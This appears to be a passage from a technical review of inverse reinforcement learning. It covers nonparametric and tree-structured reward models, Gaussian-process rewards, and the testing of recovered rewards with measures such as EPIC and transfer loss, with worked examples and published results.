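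A cell with no observations has L = 1, so the ratio is 1 and distance alone determines where it links. Unvisited states therefore tend to take the subgoal of nearby states. The model can then make predictions everywhere, but the demonstrations do not support those predictions in states the expert never visited.

This spatial version produces a true partition of the state space and infers the number of cells. It assumes that the expert always has the same subgoal in the same state. A second, temporal version links observations that are close in time, so the expert can have different subgoals on different visits to the same state.

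Šošić and colleagues also changed the likelihood, rescaling Q* in each state so that the worst action scores 0 and the best scores 1. Without this rescaling, doubling the subgoal's reward would make the expert look more competent. The old likelihood also favoured subgoals near the end of the recording and subgoals in corners, where an agent that bumps into walls tends to linger.

They compared the methods on random MDPs with 100 states and ten actions, using an expert who erred 10% of the time. When few states had rewards, all the subgoal methods clearly beat maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL. As rewards became denser, the original subgoal model did much worse, but the spatial version still outperformed every baseline. Another version fitted the original model, then gave each state the subgoal of its nearest observation. It did worse than the full spatial model, so distance helps most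 when it influences the grouping.

On a robot arm guided by hand through eight tasks, the temporal version located subgoals with over 70% less error than the original model. The researchers themselves labelled the true subgoals in the recordings. The two models differed in both prior and likelihood, so the comparison cannot show how much each change contributed.

Both versions need discrete states and actions. Šošić and colleagues explain that the subgoal idea carries over easily to continuous spaces. The obstacle is the likelihood, which requires the optimal action values for every possible subgoal location. They suggest using Michini's approximations but do not test them.

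Sampling also adds computation, with each sweep taking on the order of candidates × observations × groups × links operations. With 100 candidates, 100 observations and five groups, the spatial version needs about 120 million operations on the room's 2,400 squares. Adding 36 headings raises that to 4.3 billion, because every state has its own link. The temporal version has one link per observation, so it needs 5 million operations with or without headings, though planning still gets harder as the grid grows.

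### Rules from an Indian buffet

The Indian buffet process lets each observation join several groups, whereas the Chinese restaurant process assigns it to only one. Observations are treated as customers and groups as dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, with mean α. Customer i then takes each existing dish with probability m/i, where m is the number of earlier customers who took it, and adds a random number of new dishes, with mean α/i.

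Choi and Kim use the Indian buffet process as a prior over logical conjunctions. The customers are the designer's features, such as "within three squares of a red object", and the dishes are composite features that join them with "and". If the first two of the designer's features are both in a composite, the third joins it with probability 2/3. Each feature in a composite is negated with probability 1/2. The reward is a weighted sum of the composites.

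A 32 by 32 grid with objects of four colours has 128 supplied features, one for each colour and distance. With α = 1, the expected number of composites under the prior is 5.4, but they would average about 24 conditions each, and a composite with that many conditions would hardly ever apply. The model therefore depends on another part of the prior, an on–off switch for each supplied feature that can leave most of them unused.

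The true reward on this grid was 1 within three squares of colour 1 and two squares of colour 2, −2 near colour 1 but not colour 2, and 0 elsewhere. Choi and Kim's method found four composites, while FIRL, the tree-growing method, produced 21. Much of the difference arises because several composites can apply to the same state, whereas FIRL puts each state in exactly one cell.

Two of the four composites are exactly the true rules. The other two involve colour 3, which has no effect on the true reward. They also distort the ratio of penalty to reward, which should be 2 but comes out as 2.2 near colour 3 and 1.3 elsewhere.

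Choi and Kim scored the methods by expected value difference, averaged over ten random grids. With optimal demonstrations, their method had a smaller difference than FIRL and about the same difference as a Gaussian-process method. When the expert acted partly at random, their method beat both. On a simulated highway, it beat FIRL but did slightly worse than the Gaussian-process method.

They also tested it on real taxis in San Francisco, using 500 trips over a network of 20,531 road segments.

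| Method | Correct turns | Share of route predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL with the supplied features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| Choi and Kim | 86.28% | 48.70% |

Building features improved route prediction less than the gap to maximum-entropy IRL suggests. Bayesian IRL with no new features already accounts for 4.1 of the 5.9 percentage points gained, and the remaining 1.8 are not much larger than the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.9. Six of the nine features in the final reward were single conditions, such as "hard left turn", which drivers avoided most. The experiment is therefore a weak test of conjunctions, though a good test of prediction on real data.

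The sampler tries changing each switch, membership and negation in turn, and any change that alters the reward requires a new forward solution. With 128 supplied features and four composites, one sweep can require almost 1,300 forward solutions. Michini and How's advance preparation does not help because there is no short list of possible rewards.

### Gaussian-process rewards

Levine and colleagues followed FIRL with a method that models the reward as a Gaussian process over the supplied features. It fits reward values u at a limited set of "inducing points" and fills in the rest. The posterior mean, the method's estimate of the reward at feature values x, is

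r(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u,

where K contains the similarity between each pair of inducing points and k(x) the similarity between x and each of them. The similarity of two points is β exp(−½ Σ λ_k (x_k − x′_k)²), where β sets the overall variance and λ_k says how much feature k matters.

If position is the only feature and λ = 4, a single inducing point gives a reward of u at the point itself, 0.61u half a metre away and 0.14u a metre away. With three points at 0, 0.5 and 1 metre, the reward can rise and fall between them. At 3 metres, the reward is less than 0.2% of the largest value in u, and no choice of u can create detail there.

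Levine and colleagues put inducing points at the feature values of every visited state, which concentrates detail where the expert went. Far from these points, the estimated reward is close to zero. Fitting the model can still make a distant region unattractive by raising rewards elsewhere, but it cannot make one spot there worse than another. They therefore add inducing points at some randomly chosen states, which gives the model a little flexibility in unvisited places.

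The method finds u, β and the λ_k together by maximising the maximum-entropy log-likelihood of the demonstrations plus

−½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log|K|,

along with some terms that keep the solution stable. The first part penalises rewards that differ between similar points. The second penalises a flexible kernel, as the similarity function is called. If a feature does not help to explain the demonstrations, its λ shrinks and the reward stops depending on it. This is how the model controls its own complexity.

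An ordinary kernel has the same resolution everywhere. To handle rewards with sudden changes, Levine and colleagues first pass each feature through the same S-shaped curve as a soft split, with threshold m and width ℓ, and fit both parameters as well. With ℓ = 0.1, moving from 0.1 below m to 0.1 above it changes the output 80 times as much as moving from 0.5 above m to 0.7 above it. Fitting these parameters can therefore give each feature one zone of high resolution. If ℓ becomes small before m is in the right place, the gradient with respect to m disappears and the fit gets stuck, so they restart it from several random points.

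On a 32 by 32 grid of coloured objects, 16 example paths were enough to learn rewards that performed as well as the true one. On the highway, the method did only slightly better than competing methods on the original road but much better on new roads, which suggests that it had found the right features. Inverting K takes on the order of m³ operations for m inducing points, so using 200 points takes about 1,700 times fewer operations than using one point for each of the room's 2,400 squares, although the forward problem still covers every state.

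### What automatic complexity control costs

Katupilla and Lakshminath's *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how such samplers behave. Their model uses the Chinese restaurant process to group whole paths by reward. They tested it on a 10 by 10 grid with 20 paths, half from experts who liked red objects and half from experts who liked blue ones. They compared the model's grouping with the true one using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

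After 500 sweeps, which took 134 seconds, the sampler had found two groups and sorted every path correctly. In tests of different settings, 300 sweeps gave three groups and an index of 0.458 with η at 1, 3 or 5, four groups and 0.667 with η at 7, and four groups and 0.547 with η at 10. Someone who stopped at 300 sweeps would have reported the wrong number of experts, and lowering η from 5 would not have revealed the mistake. Running several chains from different starts is a better check.

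The recovered rewards could still be wrong when the sorting was correct. The average distance between the true and recovered weights, both scaled to length 1, was 1.355. Perpendicular vectors of that length are 1.414 apart, so the recovered weights were nearly unrelated to the true ones. One reason is that the default grid had no blue objects, so the paths contained no information about how much any expert liked blue. With three kinds of expert, the index was only 0.48 to 0.58 because their paths overlapped too much.

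Running the sampler on eight processors made it 4.79 times as fast, but the index after 100 sweeps fell from 0.80 to 0.14. The program treated two groups as the same only if their weights agreed almost exactly, and those weights drifted apart on separate processors. Katupilla and Lakshminath propose updating all the weights in one place, which should fix this.

In return, sampling gives a measure of uncertainty. Šošić and colleagues mapped their model's uncertainty about the next action. For an arm moving in a loop, it was high in the middle, where they had no data. Such a map can guide requests for new demonstrations, but it covers only the explanations that the model allows. If twenty drivers all turn left at the fork, a subgoal model could predict the next turn with high confidence, even though it cannot represent the possibility that they were avoiding a puddle on the right. Levine and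 colleagues' Gaussian process could in principle provide a measure of uncertainty about the reward itself, but they used only the mean.

### Fixing the number again

Some recent work on agents with several aims has gone back to a fixed number of components. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) write in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* that Bayesian nonparametric methods avoid fixing the number of intentions "but scale poorly", though they do not measure this. The criticism applies to some models more than others. Šošić and colleagues had made a similar one of models that run IRL several times within each sampling step. Michini and How's subgoal method avoids this repeated computation because it computes all the forward solutions before sampling.

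Sheng and colleagues choose K rewards in advance. A small recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of the path so far, gives each intention a weight at every step. The probability that intention k was behind an action is then proportional to

(network's weight for k) × (probability of the action under reward k).

This probability has the same form as in the restaurant step, with the network's weight in place of the group size. Unlike group size, the weight can reflect recent events, such as an animal having just drunk. The method alternates between computing these probabilities and refitting the network and rewards. For n steps, computing the probabilities takes on the order of nK operations, compared with nK² for models in which intentions follow a Markov chain.

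They tested it on ten thirsty mice in a maze with 127 locations. With K = 3 intentions, it found rewards for seeking water, going home and exploring, and its log-likelihood on held-out data was −0.65, compared with −0.73 for the best earlier method they tested. They chose K = 3 partly because the held-out score levelled off from four intentions onwards, and partly because the task had two obvious goals and an earlier study had used three. Trying a few values of K on held-out data is a reasonable substitute for a nonparametric prior when K is small, but it would be much less practical for choosing among hundreds of possible cells.

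Clustering whole paths is simpler still. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes an approach that alternates between assigning each path to one of several rewards and refitting those rewards. One can also group paths by how similar they look before fitting any reward, so the grouping needs no forward solutions. *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on path similarity and on density-based clustering, which doesn't need the number of groups in advance because it finds them as dense regions separated by sparse ones. But paths can look different for reasons unrelated to the agents' aims. Two people heading for the same door from opposite sides of a room would probably end up in different groups.

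Continuous spaces remain difficult. Sheng and colleagues' method stores its rewards in a table over a finite set of states, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* notes that most methods for multiple intentions handle only discrete states and do not generalise to large continuous ones.

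## Testing whether the refined reward is faithful

Sheng and colleagues scored their mouse rewards by how well those rewards predicted held-out actions. Choi and Kim used expected value difference on synthetic grids, and Dong and Wang averaged the gap between the true and recovered rewards. A reward can do well on one of these scores and badly on another, so the choice of measure should depend on what the reward is for.

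### Four questions

In the table, r is the true reward, π* is the best policy for r, and π̂ is the best policy for the recovered reward. V_r(π) is the expected total of r under π, and a prime marks a quantity in a changed environment.

| Question | Measure | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reward predict held-out actions? | Average log-probability of those actions under the fitted policy | Places and layouts absent from the demonstrations |
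| Does its best policy score well under the true reward? | Expected value difference, V_r(π*) − V_r(π̂) | Errors that don't change the best policy here |
| Do its values match the true ones, ignoring differences that can't affect behaviour? | A reward distance such as EPIC | Places the tester doesn't sample |
| Does it work when the dynamics or layout change? | Transfer loss, V′_r(π*′) − V′_r(π̂′), after planning again with both rewards | Changes the tester didn't try |

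Only the held-out score can be computed without the true reward, so it is the usual choice for real data. It is also the easiest test to pass, since Rawat and Rust's log π(a|s) reward passes it perfectly.

Expected value difference measures what most users care about, but it depends on the planner as well as the reward. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that a good reward can fail this test because the planner did badly. A bad reward can also pass. If a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B, the agent still goes to A. It chooses C, the worst state, only when it can't reach A.

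Comparing raw reward values is worse than either. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that multiplying a reward by a large constant moves it far from the original without changing which policies are better. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, yet they rank all policies in opposite orders.

EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, is Gleave and colleagues' solution. It first puts each reward into a standard form,

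C(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[ γr(s′,A,S′) − r(s,A,S′) − γr(S,A,S′) ],

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action. Any potential-based addition cancels out of C. The distance is then √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over a chosen sample of moves. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

For a partitioned reward, most of this machinery disappears. If r depends on the state alone, the formula reduces to

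C(s,a,s′) = γ( r(s′) − E[r(S)] ),

so ρ is just the correlation between the true and recovered rewards at the places the moves lead to. This also removes most of a problem that *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises, that EPIC evaluates learned rewards on transitions outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate. A reward with one value per cell has no separate values for impossible transitions, although its values in unvisited cells may still be poor.

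Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance limits the loss from using the wrong reward, but the limit is very loose. With 64 cells, four actions, γ = 0.95 and moves sampled uniformly, it can be as large as 5.2 million times the EPIC distance times the size of the reward. The limit grows with the square of the number of cells, so refinement loosens it further. Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances also remove differences between rewards that have the same average over next states. For finite state spaces, a STARC distance bounds the worst-case loss from below as well as above. But it depends on the dynamics, so a tester has to recompute it for each new layout.

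### Blocking the usual route

At the fork in the corridor, the left route has four ordinary cells and costs 4. The right route has three cells, plus an extra cost of 16 from a puddle in the first. Suppose we add a service corridor of 12 ordinary cells from the fork to a third door. The fitted reward has an extra cost of only 6, spread evenly over the three right-hand cells. It is correct in every other cell, including the service corridor, which we assume shares its reward with the dry floor elsewhere.

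| Reward | Left | Right | Service corridor | Best route | Best route with left closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 4 | 19 | 12 | left | service corridor |
| Recovered | 4 | 9 | 12 | left | right |

With everything open, the expected value difference is zero. The held-out score also barely distinguishes the recovered reward from the true one. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability that 20 drivers all go left is 99% for the true reward and 87% for the recovered one, a likelihood ratio of only 1.14.

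If the left corridor is now closed, the planner with the recovered reward goes right. The recovered reward predicts a total penalty of 9 for that route, but the true penalty is 19. The service corridor would have incurred a penalty of 12, so the loss is 7.

Refining the visited cells can't remove this loss. Every route shares the start and the fork, so changing their rewards doesn't affect the choice. Changing the left corridor's rewards affects only a route that is now closed. However finely a method splits the six visited cells, and even if it recovers the exact reward for every piece, the planner still compares 9 with 12 and goes right.

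Splitting the right-hand cells doesn't help either, because the 20 runs provide almost no evidence about them. A single run with the left corridor closed would be far more useful. The driver would take the service corridor with probability 99.9% under the true reward and 4.7% under the recovered one, a ratio of 21.

EPIC detects the error only if the tester samples the right corridor. If the tester samples only the demonstrated route, where the two rewards are identical, the distance is 0. If the tester samples the 21 cells and the finished state equally, the distance is 0.48. If the fit had put its whole extra cost of 6 in the correct cell, the right corridor would still have a total cost of 9 and the loss would still be 7, but the distance would drop to 0.05. EPIC compares the pattern of rewards and ignores their scale, while the choice between the two corridors depends on totals. I would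 therefore not accept a small EPIC distance in place of a transfer test.

The sample has to include the finished state because EPIC also ignores a constant added to every reward. Without that state, EPIC would ignore a constant added only to the cells, which affects behaviour by changing how much reward the agent gets for lingering.

Gleave and colleagues saw the same kinds of failure in a simulated maze, where they moved a wall between training and testing. A reward learned from preference comparisons had a small EPIC distance, and policies trained on it scored −5.57 in the original maze and −5.04 in the altered one. Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19 and −6.59. A state-only reward from adversarial IRL, which trains a reward and a policy together, had an EPIC distance about eight times as large. The policy trained alongside it scored −5.43 in the original maze, but a new policy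 trained from scratch on the finished reward scored −27.3. A tester should therefore always plan again from scratch, since the policy left over from fitting can score well even when the reward is poor.

They also built a reward called Mirage, which matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.017 on moves sampled from random behaviour, 0.00005 on moves from an expert, and 0.397 on moves from a mixture of the two, which gets round the wall and then wanders. Policies trained on Mirage scored about −30. The sample of moves used to test a refined reward should likewise include the planner's own routes and some random wandering from them.

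### What recent identification work adds

#### GenPQR

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* introduces GenPQR, a three-step method that makes the reward unique by fixing its average in every state. The user picks a reference mix of actions μ(a|s) and a number g(s), and requires Σ μ(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s). A common choice is to give a do-nothing action a reward of zero.

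1. Fit a classifier to the recorded actions to get u(s,a), an estimate of log π(a|s).
2. Solve Q(s,a) = u(s,a) − g(s) + γ E[ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) ] by repeated regression.
3. Set r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Σ μ(b|s) Q(s,b) + g(s).

Step 2 evaluates a fixed policy rather than searching for the best one, so the method doesn't have to solve the forward problem again for each new reward. In simulations with 200 trajectories and a rarely used reference action, the method's mean squared reward error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR, an earlier method that relies on data about that action.

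Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most about

√(C₁C₂)/(1 − γ) · [ ε + √(d_Q/n) + √(d_π/(pn)) ].

Here n is the number of transitions, ε the error from approximating Q, and d_Q and d_π the complexities of the models for Q and the policy. C₁ and C₂ measure how well the data cover the reference policy, and p is the smallest probability of any action.

If a partition represents Q, smaller cells reduce ε, but using four times as many cells doubles the second term. This is the trade-off behind coarse-to-fine fitting. If a method uses the same data to choose the cells, d_Q has to account for every partition the method could have chosen.

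The bound limits the average error over the states and actions in the data, so it can be small even when the reward in an unvisited corridor is badly wrong. The last term also becomes large when the expert almost never takes some action. At the fork, the observed frequency of going right is zero, and its logarithm is minus infinity. The usual remedy is to clip small probabilities, but the user's choice of threshold then sets the reward for going right. Clipping at 0.01 gives a logarithm of −4.6, and clipping at 0.0001 gives −9.2.

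GenPQR's constraint, that the reward's average over actions equals g(s), also doesn't suit a reward with one value per cell. If r depends only on the state, that average is r(s) itself, so the constraint would set the whole reward to g(s) regardless of the data. A tester can convert a partitioned reward to GenPQR's form and compare it with GenPQR's reward. But the policy and the dynamics fully determine a reward in that form, so the comparison can only find differences in behaviour.

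By another theorem, using log π as the reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies if the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Someone who only wants to rank policies in an unchanged building therefore doesn't need the true reward, and may not need to refine at all.

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, build on the same result to give confidence intervals for policy values. One case they cover is an agent that chooses again from a restricted set of actions, which is what happens when someone closes the left corridor. The theory assumes that every action has at least some minimum probability in the data. Under the true reward at the fork, about one driver in 3,000 would take the service corridor and one in 3.3 million would go right. The model could in principle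 learn from such choices which is the better second option, but 20 runs are nowhere near enough.

#### Averaging over consistent rewards

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) plan with the average, or centroid, of a bounded set of the rewards that explain the expert's behaviour, rather than picking one of them. Because a policy's value is linear in the reward, this plan has the smallest average loss over the set.

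The same idea works for a partition. Suppose the left corridor at the fork is closed, and the extra cost on the right is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 23. The average is 13, which brings the cost of the right corridor to 16, and the planner correctly takes the service corridor. If the upper limit is 9 instead, the average is 6 and the planner goes right. The demonstrations supply a rough lower limit, but the upper limit is an assumption, and in this example it determines the route. Averaging makes that assumption explicit, which is better than hiding it in a weight penalty.

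Lazzati and Metelli's own centroid, which isn't restricted to one value per cell, gives a reward of 1 to an optimal expert's demonstrated action in each visited state and 0 to the other actions there. In states missing from the data, their estimate is the constant 1/A, where A is the number of actions, so it can't be used to tell which unvisited corridor is worse. In their 10 by 10 grid worlds, the new environment reversed the directions of movement, and the resulting policies favored repeating the expert's actions. At the fork, if pushing against a closed entrance leaves the robot in place, it gets the maximum reward of 1 per step by pushing left forever without getting through. A reward attached to places is safer for this kind of transfer.

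Another way to choose among consistent rewards is to prefer the simplest. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, find the time-varying reward with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each interval as far as one constant reward can explain the behavior, and provably finds the minimum number of changes. The proof depends on the order of time steps, so it doesn't carry over to cells in a room, which have no such order.

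#### Consistent estimation in nonlinear systems

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, assume known dynamics and a cost that is a weighted sum of known features. They approximate the value function with polynomials and estimate it together with the cost weights in a single convex programme. As the polynomial degree and the number of demonstrations increase, the expert's behaviour becomes optimal for the estimated cost. The estimated weights converge only if the true weights are unique up to scale, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether they are.

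Two assumptions matter for partitions. As in Kamoutsi and colleagues' theory, the features can't have jumps, which rules out cells with sharp edges. The starting states must also cover the whole space, so that the expert eventually demonstrates what to do everywhere. The drivers at the fork don't meet this second assumption because they all start in the same place.

In their pendulum experiment, the error in the cost weights fell quickly until there were about 100 samples, then levelled off at around 5% with low-degree polynomials and 2% with higher-degree ones, because the polynomial approximation was by then limiting the accuracy. This suggests that, with a partition, a similar plateau would be a reason to split cells, and an error that is still falling would be a reason to collect more runs first.

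### A test protocol

A fair test starts with a known reward. I would use at least two, one that is flat except for a small puddle and one that varies smoothly everywhere, because adaptive cells should help much more with the first. The puddle's edge shouldn't line up with any cell boundary. The simulated expert should plan on a finer grid than any model under test, so that no model benefits from sharing the expert's approximations.

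The adaptive method then needs three competitors.

| Competitor | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|
| Uniform grid at the finest cell size | Accuracy lost and time saved by refining only some cells |
| Uniform grid with the same number of cells | The benefit of placing the cells adaptively |
| Smooth model with evenly spaced basis functions | The benefit of using cells at all |

For the 694-cell grid from the earlier calculation, the fine comparison grid has 4,096 cells and the matched one has 676 (26 by 26). The matched grid is easy to forget, but without it, a gain from having more cells than the starting grid looks like a gain from putting them in the right places. All the models should get the same penalty search and planning grid.

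The rest of the test runs as follows.

1. Fit every model to 10, 40, 160 and 640 runs, and repeat each fit on 20 fresh sets of demonstrations. Sampling error should roughly halve at each step, while the error from large cells stays put.
2. Hold out whole runs and record their log-likelihood.
3. Plan from scratch with each reward and compute the expected value difference from many starting points, including some that the expert never used.
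4. Compute EPIC over a mixture of expert, random and planned moves.
5. Close the most popular route, then add wheel slip, and plan again each time. Slip can separate rewards that look identical without it. Gleave and colleagues give an example on a 3 by 3 grid, where two rewards have the same best policy until the agent may slip off a cliff.
6. Record the total computing time, including split scores, rejected splits, new transition estimates, restarts and the penalty search.

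The last step matters because the time for the final fit alone understates how long an adaptive method takes, especially one that splits cells one at a time. Plotting transfer loss against total time would allow a fair comparison of all the models. No published test of a coarse-to-fine IRL method seems to include all of these comparisons.

### Four failures and their signs

Some of the cells added by refinement only fit noise. Each cell in a two-dimensional, 64-cell grid can be halved along either axis, which gives 128 possible splits. If each has a 5% chance of looking useful by luck, about six will. Adding these splits raises the training likelihood while the held-out likelihood stays flat or falls, and the new cells appear in different places when the tester refits on a different sample of runs. Choosing splits with half of the runs and checking them with the other half catches most of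 the splits that fit noise.

Errors are harder to spot in regions that the robot rarely reaches but where losses are large, because the average loss can stay low. Suppose one start in 200 leads the robot into a stairwell, with a loss of 100, and every other start is harmless. The average loss is 0.5, which might look excellent, and a test with 40 random starts has an 82% chance of missing the stairwell. The signs of such an error are a worst loss far above the mean and planned paths through cells with hardly any demonstrations. Random starts are a poor way to look for either, so the tester should start some runs beside those cells.

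A planner may also exploit the jumps in reward at cell edges. In a square cell, 19% of the area lies within a twentieth of the cell's width from an edge. If the plan keeps the robot in that strip most of the time, something is probably wrong, although a real boundary such as a kerb could also explain it. Moving all the cell edges by a few per cent and planning again can distinguish the two cases, because a path that follows a kerb will stay where it is. Another sign of exploitation is that the planner collects much more of the recovered reward than the expert does, but less of the true reward.

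Finally, a tree that first splits a room in the wrong place can keep that boundary, so later splits have to work around it. Shifting the starting grid by half a cell and rerunning the whole method tests for this problem. If the two final rewards predict held-out runs equally well but send the robot different ways in the transfer tests, the starting grid has influenced the result too much. Refitting the final cells from zero instead tests whether the warm start got stuck. When the fit is convex, this refit gives the same answer as the warm start even if the cells are badly placed, so correcting the boundaries requires merging cells or regrowing the tree, as FIRL does in every round.

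## Reading and auditing a partitioned reward

All the tests so far require planning with the reward. A reward made of regions can also be checked by reading it, which takes less work. If a leaf rewards a robot for sitting in a puddle, anyone who knows the task can object before the robot moves.

This only works if the tree has few leaves. A tree with 17 leaves has 16 yes-or-no rules, which a patient person can read through, but the 694-cell grid is readable only as a map, which shows just two dimensions. The variables also have to mean something to the reader, such as "distance to the door" rather than the weight of a wavelet. Each reward value should follow from a short chain of rules, ideally one that leads back to the data behind it. The hardest condition to meet is stability. If leaving out one run changes the first split, that split reflects the sample rather than the expert.

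### Reward trees from preferences

Bewley and Lecue (2022) designed a reward tree for this purpose in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. It learns from preference labels on pairs of runs instead of demonstrations. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) revised the method, which has four stages.

The first stage gives each run i a total score gᵢ. It assumes that a person prefers run j to run i with probability 1/(1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ)), and chooses the scores that minimise

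Σ log(1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ)), summed over all labels of the form "j is better than i".

The second stage turns these scores into a reward for each leaf l of a given tree. If run i has Tᵢ steps and spends n_il of them in leaf l, then

r_l = Σᵢ (gᵢ/Tᵢ) n_il / Σᵢ n_il.

Every step gets an equal share of its run's score, and the leaf's reward is the average share of the steps inside it.

The third stage grows the tree from a single leaf. It tries every threshold on every feature in every leaf and makes the split that leaves the fewest wrongly predicted preferences, counting ties as wrong. The original version instead reduced the variance of the shares within leaves, as ordinary regression trees do. The fourth stage prunes the tree by removing rules one at a time until a single leaf remains. It then keeps the tree from that sequence with the lowest value of the number of wrongly predicted preferences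 plus α times the number of leaves.

Suppose a robot makes three runs, A, B and C, of ten steps each in the room with the puddle, and the only features are "in the puddle" and "in the doorway". Four people compare A with B, and three prefer A. Four compare B with C, and three prefer B. Both gaps in score are log 3, and since the scale is arbitrary, we can set the scores to 20, 10 and 0.

| Run | Steps in puddle | Steps on open floor | Steps in doorway | Score | Total under the three-leaf tree |
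|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

With one leaf, all runs tie and all eight labels count as wrong. Splitting off the puddle reduces the errors to five, because A and B still tie. Splitting off the doorway as well leaves only the two minority votes wrong, and no reward could satisfy those along with the majority. With all three leaves, the rewards are 0 for the puddle, (5×2 + 10×1 + 5×0)/20 = 1 for the open floor and 2 for the doorway. Pruning keeps all three leaves if α is below 3.

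The method gives the open floor a reward of 1 per step partly because run A crossed it on the way to the door. It does not check whether people liked run A because of that crossing.

Only the first stage really depends on preference labels. With demonstrations alone, there is no reason to score one expert run above another, and if all the runs have the same score and length, the second stage gives every leaf the same reward. One could instead label each expert run as better than a run from the current planner, which is close to what boosted maximum margin planning does. Growing and pruning need only some way to score a candidate tree, so the likelihood of held-out demonstrations could replace the count of wrong preferences, though each candidate would need a refit. FIRL already grows and prunes its trees from demonstrations. In Bewley and Lecue's tests with human labels, no tree split on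 an action, which mildly supports using rewards that depend on the state alone.

### The aircraft-handling study

Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, tested the method on a simulated fast jet. In the Follow task, the agent had to turn onto another jet's straight path and stay on it. In Chase, it had to pursue a jet that turned at random, and in Land, it had to approach a runway. Engineers helped choose 30 features, such as distance, altitude and roll.

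A program with a hidden reward function, rather than a pilot, supplied 1,000 error-free labels on 200 runs, which the agent produced while it was learning. After each new run, the method regrew the tree from a single leaf, because extending the old tree had preserved poor early splits. The baseline was a neural network with three layers of 256 units.

The table gives the median regret over ten repeats, where 0 means the agent did as well as one planning with the hidden reward and 1 means it did no better than a random policy.

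| Task | Neural network | Tree, splits by wrong preferences | Tree, splits by variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

Trees of about 20 leaves therefore lost a little on two tasks and more on Follow. The hidden reward for Follow was a linear function of its features, which a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that the gap narrows as the true reward becomes less linear, but say that this needs more experiments. The negative figure means that agents flew slightly better with the learned reward than with the true one, possibly because the learned reward gave more helpful feedback along the way.

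On Follow and Land, the trees split by the number of mispredicted preferences predicted the labels better than the network did, but their agents flew worse. A designer who picks a reward by label accuracy could therefore end up with an agent that flies worse.

Poor data did surprisingly little damage. With five repeats per setting, training on only a quarter of the labels or a quarter of the runs caused no major drop in performance, which also held up until about 20% of the labels were wrong. Bewley and colleagues also made the labelling program favour the last part of each run, as a forgetful person might. The network stayed ahead in most of these tests, but its lead shrank as conditions got harder.

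They then closely examined the Chase tree with the lowest regret, which had 17 leaves. The hidden reward favoured a distance of 20, a clear line of sight and level wings, and heavily penalised altitudes below 50. The tree contained the altitude rule, and its agent broke that rule in only eight of 500 flights. The tree missed the ideal distance. The lowest distance in any of its rules was 43.3, so no distance rule could distinguish 20 from 5.

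The most useful part of the exercise was tracing rewards back to labels. The low-altitude leaf held 30 steps from four runs. All 49 labels comparing a run that entered this leaf with a run that entered its neighbour favoured the run that stayed out of the low-altitude leaf. Another leaf had a high reward based on a single step from the eighth-best run, taken at a distance of more than 73. That step had only received its share of the run's good score. Such an error would be very hard to find in a network.

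### Soft splits and clear rules

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, replaced the staged search with soft splits, which use an S-shaped curve instead of a threshold. Each curve acts on a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a single variable, and gradient descent fits the whole tree to the preference labels at once. The soft reward is the average of the leaf rewards, weighted by the probability of reaching each leaf. After training, the tree can instead produce a hard reward, which uses only the most probable leaf.

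The hard reward is far easier to trace than the soft reward. In a tree of depth 4, the hard reward comes from one leaf, reached through four decisions, while the soft reward mixes 16 leaves using 15 decisions. But the hard reward gives a learning agent less guidance.

| Task and measure | Soft reward | Hard reward | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, usual start (200 is perfect) | 190.9 | 200.0 | 156.3 |
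| CartPole, start at edge of track | 8.8 | 7.7 | 20.7 |
| Grid of digits 0–3, % of best return | 98.1 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Grid of digits 0–9, % of best return | 97.3 | 92.9 | 97.7 |
| Breakout, mean of middle half of scores | 12.8 | 16.6 | 48.9 |
| Beam Rider, mean of middle half of scores | 94.9 | 64.1 | 254.9 |

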